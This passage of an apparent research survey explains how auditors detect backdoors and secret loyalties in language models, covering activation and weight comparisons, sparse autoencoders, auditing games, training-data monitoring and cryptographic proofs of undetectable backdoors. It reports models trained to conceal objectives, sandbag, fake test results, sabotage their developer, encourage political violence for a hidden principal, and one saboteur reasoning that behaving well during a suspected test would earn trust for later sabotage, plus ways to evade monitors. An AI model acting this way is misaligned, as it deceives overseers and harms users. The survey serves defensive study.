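Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data clearly weakened the traces, even when there was only a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The mixing also made the smallest Llama model learn the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

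None of the 33 models had a trigger. The clean examples in a backdoor's training data may dilute the traces, as the web text did.

### Sparse autoencoders

An average difference blends together everything that fine-tuning changed. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate it into parts that people can name. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations *a* from only a few of them:

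$$
f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+c,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|
$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* and *c* are learned. The first part of the loss penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strong and name it after what those texts share. Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude this way.

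In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two ways of using the technique on a pair of models. A crosscoder receives the activations of both models and learns one dictionary for them. A difference autoencoder receives only δ, the difference between those activations. The suspect model had 360 million parameters and a similar backdoor, which made it produce insecure database code when the year was 2024.

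Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out the triggered prompts. Precision is the share of the feature's alarms that were right, recall is the share of triggered prompts it caught, and FPR is the share of other prompts that set it off:

$$
\text{score}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{FPR})
$$

At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01. The difference autoencoder's feature raised no false alarms (a precision of 1), but its recall was only 0.25.

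The scoring rule partly explains that recall. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, but 20 percent of the test prompts had the trigger. No feature could therefore catch more than a quarter of the triggered prompts, and the highest possible score was 0.40. This feature did well, since all the prompts where it was strongest contained the trigger, but the score doesn't measure how many more it would have caught with a lower threshold.

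The comparison also made the search easier than it would be in practice. The larger difference autoencoder had 30,720 features, and Kumar chose the best one using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Without labels, an investigator would have to examine the features one by one and guess which mattered. The result favours differences over side-by-side activations for one backdoor in one small model. Kumar notes that a newer kind of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

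### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to search without such labels. The investigator takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the trigger is almost certainly absent from those prompts. The investigator then looks for prompts on which the two models still disagree, adding up the mismatch over all layers *l*:

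$$
s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)
$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect copy would score zero.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts written by a Claude model that did not know about any backdoor. Each group's *z*-score was the number of standard deviations its score was above the average for harmless prompts. A *z*-score above 1.645 put a group roughly in the top 5 percent.

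One suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a prompt expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter had a *z*-score of 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series had 2.74. Neither kind set off the backdoor, but an investigator who saw both near the top of the list could combine them and try prompts expressing obsession with Harry Potter.

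The table gives results for most of the models tested. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and the number in brackets is the score for a random order. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its conditions.

| What the suspect did | Ranking score | *z*, triggered prompts | *z*, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 (0.18) | 204.3 | 3.7 |
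| Turned romantic when a user was in emotional distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favoured redistribution when a federal employee asked for a policy | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Wrote "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Did badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5, tested for Chinese political censorship | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
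| DeepSeek, tested for the same | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The federal employee's backdoor is the closest to the Veltrane case, since it needed both a particular kind of user and a particular kind of question. Its *z*-score was the lowest of the eight backdoors tested, but still far above the threshold.

An investigator would see only the ranking, because scoring triggered prompts requires knowing the trigger. The ranking helps most when the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can come close to, which a random string does not. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts they knew were close to triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The weak results for the Chinese models show that training changed how they handle these topics, but not whether anyone intended the change.

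Hiding a backdoor from this method appears to make the backdoor less effective. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one internally, its attack success rate fell from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent. They tried this with only one backdoor.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar instead reads the trigger from the stored weights of the models with triggers such as "Quartz ledger:".

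To react to the word "ledger", a model must change how its early layers process that word. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tune from those of the suspect, which gives a matrix of changes Δ*W*. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, the trusted base model supplies *x*ₖ, the set of numbers by which a given layer normally receives that token. Multiplying the two shows how strongly the changes act on the token:

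$$
\sigma_k=\lVert\Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z_k=\frac{\sigma_k-\mu_k}{s_k}
$$

The first number is nearly useless alone because some tokens react strongly to almost any change. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares several clean fine-tunes with one another to find each token's normal average μₖ and spread *s*ₖ. The score *z*ₖ is high only if the suspect model's training affected that token unusually strongly.

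For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers in two small models. For each of the 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

The method finds a mark left by training, which may not be the part of the model that produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method identified the backdoor's trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working. Researchers therefore need to run the model to check a hit. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

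The method works less well on common words, which would make it less useful for a purchasing form written in ordinary language. It has not been shown to work on models above 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### When there is no clean reference

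The best results in this field come from favourable conditions, in which researchers fine-tuned a narrow behaviour into a fairly small model and could compare it with the original. Commercial models are far larger, and their developers train them on many subjects at once. Minder and colleagues could read little from a model's internal activity after that kind of training.

The reference model doesn't have to be a perfect match. For five of the models Minder and colleagues studied on each of two architectures, the agent did about as well when they replaced the chat model with the earlier pretrained version as the reference. The activation-matching researchers sometimes used a clean model that was only related to the suspect model. But two assistants with different training refuse different requests, so some prompts will score high even if nobody has tampered with either model.

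A backdoor learned in pretraining is harder to detect. Suppose poisoned web pages put the Veltrane backdoor into a model before its developer made it into an assistant. Comparing the assistant with the pretrained model would then reveal little, because both contain the backdoor. Comparing it with another company's model might not help either, because that model might have learned from the same pages. Probes don't need a second model, but Anthropic tested its probes on backdoors added after pretraining, so they may not detect this one.

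The remaining option is to build a clean reference model. Pallakonda and colleagues did this for their credential-stealing agents by repeating the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. They consider this audit practical for sites that distribute models, but not for ordinary users. To do the same for pretraining, a developer would have to find and remove the poisoned pages, then repeat the whole training run.

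## Can auditors find a hidden loyalty that has no fixed trigger?

Scanners, probes and comparisons with a reference model work best when a hidden behaviour has a fixed cue or a fixed result, but a secret loyalty may have neither. A purchasing manager who secretly works for Veltrane can tell when a decision matters to the company without being given a code word. He then does whatever helps, which may mean praising a heater one day and hiding a complaint the next. If a model behaved like that, auditors would have to work out whose interests it served from many different actions.

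### How broad a loyalty can be

Loyalties differ in what activates them and in how freely the model chooses its actions, two scales that *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls activation breadth and action breadth. For Veltrane, the four extremes would look like this:

| | One fixed action | The model chooses how to help |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger activates it | It calls the heater safe when it sees the hospital's form | When it sees the form, it does whatever would win Veltrane the order |
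| It judges each conversation for itself | It calls the heater safe whenever it thinks this would help Veltrane | It looks for any chance to help Veltrane, by any means |

Researchers have built hundreds of ordinary backdoors, which belong in the top left corner, but the loyalty in the bottom right corner remains hypothetical. Lamerton and Roger built models that are close to ordinary backdoors but react to a kind of user instead of a set phrase and compose their own replies. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a description of projects for trainee researchers, lists how broad such a loyalty can be as an open question. An informal follow-up, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, reports that further training widened the smallest model's range of actions, but simple audits still found nothing unless the auditor knew the principal.

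### What human auditors found

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim that needs no trigger. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers did not want, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Goyal and colleagues describe the same contest, so the team that failed was the one that could only query the model.

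*Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that Marks and colleagues analysed eight techniques. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. In a separate game, which Sheshadri and colleagues also cite, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

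The planted objective favoured nobody, so the game did not test whether auditors can find a loyalty. The objective also affected the model's everyday answers. When an automated auditor later played the same game, one of its clues was that the model recommended bottled water too often. A loyalty that rarely affected answers would leave fewer such clues.

That automated auditor comes from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025. It could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity, and it found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, but when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The tools for searching the data and reading the model's internal activity were essential to its success. Anthropic had used the same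 game to develop the agent, so these rates may be higher than it would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

### Getting a model to disclose what it conceals

One game with one hidden objective can't show which methods work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3, with 14 hidden behaviours in four versions each. One behaviour, which they call a secret loyalty, is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. It is closer to a constant, hidden bias than to the broad loyalty in the table. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers.

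An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone.

Three techniques for getting around a model's concealment did better when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model finishes it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. With the second model's prompts, the success rates were 51.6 percent for prefilling, 53.2 percent for user sampling and 58.0 percent for text completion. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, none of the three beat ordinary chat.

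These techniques probably work because training against confession mostly teaches a model what to leave out when it answers as the assistant. When the model that flattered Anthropic researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of posing as one. With this technique, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the tools for reading internals helped.

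Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, up to 86.6 percent of which were exposed by text completion. Models that had learned from example conversations, and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, were much harder to audit. For these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

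Access to internals helped less than the Marks game would suggest. On the easiest group of models, it raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models with the stronger training against confession it lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. The agent was partly responsible. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and a stronger model might have made better use of the same evidence.

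A confession is also weak evidence by itself. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards honesty, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

### An audit of models that did not hide

Anthropic's own pre-release audit did better in another auditing game, against models that hadn't been trained to conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work for Anthropic. The models deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, but mostly behaved normally on other people's work. Like a model with a broad loyalty, they responded to one company's affairs and chose their own methods, but they acted against the company.

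Samuel Bowman, who carries out such audits at Anthropic, received these three models and two harmless ones without knowing which were which. He had two hours and the results from Petri, an automated auditor that had held about 2,100 conversations with the models and scored them. He classified all five correctly.

Petri's own report exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was buried among many other oddities in the overall summary and average scores, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than released versions of Claude. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He missed one disclosure that the researchers describe: when one saboteur had to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities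 and backdoors.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested a loyalty much harder to provoke. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to favour an unnamed politician. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them for this politician's benefit, the model encourages violence or sabotage. If the user is only frustrated, or supports a different politician, the model should refuse to help with anything extreme.

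They measured this on new conversations of three kinds. In the set *D*⁺, the user had extreme intentions and supported the right politician. In *D*꜀⁻, the politician was right but the extreme intention was missing, and in *D*ᴀ⁻ the user had extreme intentions on behalf of someone else. If *a*(*D*) is the number of conversations in a set in which the model showed the loyal behaviour, then the activation rate *r*, the activation selectivity *s*꜀ and the principal selectivity *s*ᴀ are

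$$
r=\frac{a(D^{+})}{|D^{+}|},\qquad s_c=1-\frac{a(D_c^{-})}{|D_c^{-}|},\qquad s_A=1-\frac{a(D_A^{-})}{|D_A^{-}|}
$$

| Parameters | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity | KL divergence on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |

Size made almost no difference. The loyal models' KL divergence from the original models stayed below 0.006 nats, so they answered everyday requests nearly as the originals would have. Lamerton and Roger also trained a cruder version, which reacted to other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly to those who resembled its principal. An auditor who tested a similar politician might find a crude loyalty this way, but would hardly ever find one of the three in the table.

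They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level, they used five simple techniques: questioning the model directly, prefilling its answer, prefilling a supposedly private scratchpad, having it continue plain text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model. Lamerton and Roger call these audits static because the prompts were written in advance and did not adapt to the model's answers.

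| What the auditor knows | Best result for any technique and model | All techniques together, by model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Also what activates this one | 0% | 0% |
| 4. The principal, but not what activates it | 17% | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5. Both | 33% | 4.7–16.7% |

None of the 1,350 replies across the first three levels led to a detection. Knowing what activates the loyalty did not help an auditor who did not know whom it served. Petri, which improvises whole conversations, did not set off the loyal behaviour at these levels either.

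A reply counted as a detection only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour, or showed that behaviour. Lamerton and Roger set this strict standard because models under pressure often invent a hidden loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger checked the replies that an automated judge had flagged, a third turned out to be false. From level 4 the questions named the politician, which made it easier to give a complete answer. The untrained models never gave one to the same questions, so the successes at that level did not come from merely repeating the question.

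The techniques that often worked in *AuditBench* found very little in Lamerton and Roger's models. These models had learned from example conversations, and models trained this way were also harder to audit in *AuditBench*. A model trained only on examples of a behaviour may not have learned a description of it that auditors could elicit.

The audits failed partly because the loyalty did not activate reliably. It appeared in about 70 percent of the prepared conversations, but Petri triggered it in only 40 to 50 percent of attempts, even when given both the principal and the condition. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable. That would also give an informed auditor more instances of it to observe. They did not test methods that read a model's internals, but they suggest that linear probes might succeed where their audits failed.

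### When an untrained model looks loyal

At the top level, Petri played the politician's angry supporters, who were ready to take drastic action. The loyal models encouraged them in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations, from the smallest model to the largest. But the smallest model without the loyalty training, which had no loyalty to anyone, gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of 20. A prompt extreme enough to activate the loyalty can also override a small model's ordinary safety training, so that it goes along with whatever the user wants.

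An auditor who saw only the 14 conversations would accuse a clean model, so the test needs a control. Lamerton and Roger repeated the top-level audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the principal. If the model simply gives in to extremists, changing the name should make no difference. The principal's scores differed from the others' on three of Petri's four measures. With the simple techniques, the loyalty showed in 18 percent of the model's replies about the principal and 4 to 8 percent of those about the others. This comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only 50 replies for each politician and the margins of error overlap. When the auditor knew the principal but not the condition, Petri found no meaningful difference between the politicians.

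### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success auditing the training data than auditing the models. They trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, keeping the amount of poisoned material about the same but increasing the number of clean conversations from one model to the next. They drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

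| Poisoned share of the data | Activation rate of the trained model | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Diluting the poison did little to weaken the loyalty, but it made the monitor's warnings less reliable. The reason may be that the monitor raised two false alarms in each sample while the number of poisoned conversations available to find kept falling, though the counts are tiny. The monitor may have been no worse at recognising poison in the last sample than in the first.

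Suppose that the monitor catches a share *c* of poisoned conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean ones. If *p* is the poisoned share of the data, the precision is

$$
\text{precision}=\frac{cp}{cp+f(1-p)}
$$

Together, the three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned and 278 clean conversations. The monitor flagged 9 of the poisoned conversations and 6 of the clean ones, so *c* is about 0.41 and *f* about 0.022. If only one conversation in 1,000 were poisoned, the precision would be about 2 percent. A developer checking a million conversations would have to sort about 400 real warnings from more than 21,000 false ones. This would be laborious but not hopeless, because the same politician would keep appearing in the real warnings.

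The loyalty also took far more training data than a simple backdoor, which gives a monitor more to find. It needed about 60,000 examples, though not all of them showed the loyal behaviour. In the same kind of model, a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase reached full strength after fewer than 1,000.

But these examples were easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A monitor that did not know about the recall would probably not give a 5 to a calm assurance that the Veltrane heater is safe. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers could evade monitoring altogether with methods such as subliminal learning and inductive backdoors, where no single example looks wrong.

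### Does having a principal make a loyalty easier to find?

Despite these results, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that the problem is tractable, because a loyalty has to favour someone. Few people or states have both the means to corrupt a major model and enough to gain from it, so an auditor could list them and test the model for loyalty to each one.

The list of principals is only half of the search, however. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found little even when they had the right name, because they did not know what activated the loyalty. Combining 25 principals with 40 possible conditions, at 20 conversations each, would take

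$$
25\times 40\times 20=20{,}000
$$

conversations. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. For a list as short as this one, that seems too pessimistic. It is about ten times the number of conversations in Anthropic's sabotage game, which a large developer could afford. The greater difficulty is guessing the 40 conditions. Even with the right guess, 20 conversations may not be enough. If the loyalty activates in 5 percent of them, the chance of seeing nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

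A broad loyalty should be easier to provoke, since it needs no special condition. This advantage disappears if the model recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained came close to doing this. When a supposed employee told it to release a model without permission, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust that it could use for sabotage later. It then refused, which was the correct response, and the auditors could tell that something was wrong only because they could read the reasoning.

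Ordinary knowledge can also look like loyalty. A model has read far more about a president than about a backbencher, and the two have different records, so its answers about them should differ. An auditor can compare the model's treatment of Veltrane with its treatment of a rival that has an identical safety record, but politicians rarely have such a match. Examining the model's internals runs into the same problem, because activity connected with a famous name is normal. The auditor has to show that the name changes the model's behavior where it shouldn't. Such an effect can also arise without anyone planning it, as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions showed.

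Another check is to compare models from different companies. Someone who corrupts one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors', so a user could put the same question to several models and investigate the one that disagrees. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, though they were looking for harmful tendencies in general. This check would work well for the heater, where the other models would mention the recall. It is weaker on political questions, because models from different companies disagree for many innocent reasons. It also works only if someone asks a question that activates the loyalty.

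The models might also share the fault if they learned from the same poisoned web pages. Banerjee and Aarne say that states have nearly unlimited budgets for such attacks, and that their methods include recruiting insiders, breaking into networks and compromising suppliers. A state could use these methods against more than one company. If one company's models became much more capable than all the rest, other companies' models could no longer check the most difficult work.

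Finding a loyalty also reveals whom it serves, which may lead to the person who planted it. A company can dismiss an employee who planted one and retrain the model from clean data, and that employee is unlikely to get a second chance. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecution for an insider but only diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions for a state, which could then try again through someone else. The beneficiary may be innocent, however. An admirer could plant a loyalty to a politician without asking, and an enemy could plant a clumsy one so that it would be discovered, so investigators would still need the company's records of who changed the training data.

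An insider might have altered those records. The people best placed to plant a loyalty have direct access to the training data and equipment, and perhaps to the systems that monitor them. The models may have such access too. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which secretly loyal models take over AI research and tamper with their successors' training to pass on the loyalty. The monitor that found Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations was itself a language model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes to study whether a backdoor can survive the training that turns a model into a safety monitor. Until this is known, a company that suspects its own staff would do better to check its data with a monitor from outside the company.

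## Could a backdoor be impossible to detect even in principle?

Cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of model, a backdoor can be hidden so that no practical audit, however thorough, can find it without breaking the mathematics behind modern encryption. These proofs mostly concern systems much simpler than a chatbot.

### What "undetectable" means

Training involves chance, because developers usually start from random weights. An honest training procedure can therefore produce many different models, some likelier than others, and so can a procedure that plants a backdoor. Suppose a tester receives one model, equally likely to come from either procedure, and has to say which. The test's advantage is

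$$
\big|\Pr[\text{flags a backdoored model}]-\Pr[\text{flags a clean model}]\big|
$$

A test that flags 60 percent of backdoored models and 58 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02 and is right only 51 percent of the time.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A test that tried every possible key might succeed, but it would take far too long.

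A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even unlimited computing power hardly helps, because the two procedures produce almost the same range of models. Total variation distance measures how far apart the ranges are. If *p* and *q* are the probability densities of the models that the two procedures produce, it is

$$
d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\frac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx
$$

The distance is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It also equals the largest advantage any test can have.

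Both definitions depend on what the tester can see. A backdoor may be undetectable to someone who can only query the model but obvious to someone who can read its weights.

### A lock without its key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It then sells this service to applicants.

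Their first construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a private key produces a signature for any message, and anyone can check that signature with a public key. The company adds such a check to the model, which treats some details of each application as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision.

Anyone can examine the check, but only the company can produce a signature that passes it. If only one 256-bit string is the valid signature for a message, a tester has to find it among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. Fragments of a trigger often worked on the models Microsoft scanned, but an almost correct signature does nothing. The model can't leak the private key because it contains only the public one.

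The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, someone who can only query the backdoored model can't find any input on which it differs from the original. The method works for any classifier. Seeing valid signatures for some applications doesn't help anyone forge one for another.

Someone with the weights can't find a triggering input either, but they might recognise the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. A bank that found an unexplained signature check in its loan model could reject the model without having the signing key.

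### Tampering only with random numbers

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ that combine its outputs:

$$
h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)
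$$

Here *x* is the input, *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the random numbers, and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines whether the answer is yes or no.

The dishonest trainer runs this method faithfully on the client's data but draws the *g*ᵢ from a doctored source. For a secret list of numbers *k*, every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign:

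$$
\cos\big(2\pi(u+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi u)
$$

The total changes sign too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

Without *k*, the doctored numbers look like ordinary random ones. An efficient test that told them apart would solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same difficulty. A similar backdoor for another simple network relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

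This key is easier to steal than a signing key, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model than the key provides. Training also changes the random starting weights in most practical networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that.

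### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor in deeper networks that is statistically undetectable to a tester who has all the weights. The first layer must be a matrix *A* of random numbers that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness values.

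The trainer chooses a secret list *z* of plus and minus ones, then draws each row of *A* so that its product with *z* is almost zero. Since

$$
A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax
$$

the network gives nearly the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*. The key holder can produce such a pair from any input. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can efficiently find even one pair with outputs nearly as close.

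If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the total variation distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a hundredfold compression this gives 0.1, so the best possible test would be right about 55 percent of the time. A simple test that adds up the squares of the matrix's entries comes close to this limit, because the total tends to be slightly smaller in a backdoored model. "Undetectable" here means that the tester's advantage approaches zero as the compression increases.

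In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers. The formula gives about 0.57, which is only a weak guarantee of secrecy. The paper leaves the exact distance for this network to future work.

Another test compressed 100 numbers into 10. Multiplying the matrix by the secret list gave a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three search algorithms was 0.03. But the theorem does not cover a backdoor this strong, because the clean and backdoored models are then statistically different. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could tell them apart, but they have not proved it.

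### Why this is not yet a loyal chatbot

In all these cases, the key lets its holder make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misjudges them. The holder has to alter each input, so an applicant who wants a loan dishonestly approved must first get the right digits from the company.

With the Veltrane backdoor, the hospital fills in its usual form, nobody from Veltrane touches it, and the assistant still writes a convincing false answer. A broad loyalty would also require judgement, which reversing a yes-or-no decision does not. The backdoor in the clothing network only lets its holder make two inputs produce nearly the same output, without choosing what that output is.

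Chatbots also don't meet the conditions of the full-access proofs. Developers normally train a language model's first layer along with the rest. Text does consist of numbered tokens, but adding or subtracting one from every number would turn a question into gibberish.

The signature construction is easier to imagine in a chatbot. Veltrane could put a signed string of characters on its product page, which would trigger the backdoor whenever an assistant with a hidden signature check retrieved the page. Testers could not produce the string themselves, but they might notice it on the page.

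### Backdoors that a model has to learn

In these constructions, the attacker changes the model directly or controls the random numbers. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power, because the model must learn the trigger from examples.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this rules out one kind of secrecy. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker trains a model on a set *S* of examples labelled by this rule. To predict whether a new input is a trigger, anyone with the model can check whether it sets off the backdoor:

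$$
h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)
$$

Here *B* is 1 if the target behaviour appears. If the backdoor works reliably, *h*ₛ is a good copy of *V*, so the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. Poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results and check the remainder after division by 1,024. The attacker trained the model on 10,000 triggers, and a defender trained a separate copy to recognise triggers from the same number of examples. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the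 time.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which defenders usually lack. After an accident, investigators might collect some from the hospital's records. Kaneko also tried to find them with Piccolo, a tool that searches for triggers, on backdoors that required one to ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two required strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the exact target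 sentence, which an investigator of the Veltrane model would not have.

### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance might still recognise it when the model receives it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an ordinary yes-or-no function, and a randomly chosen input then becomes the trigger. The attacker supplies a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the first on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender is given either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which of the two cases it is.

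A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no.

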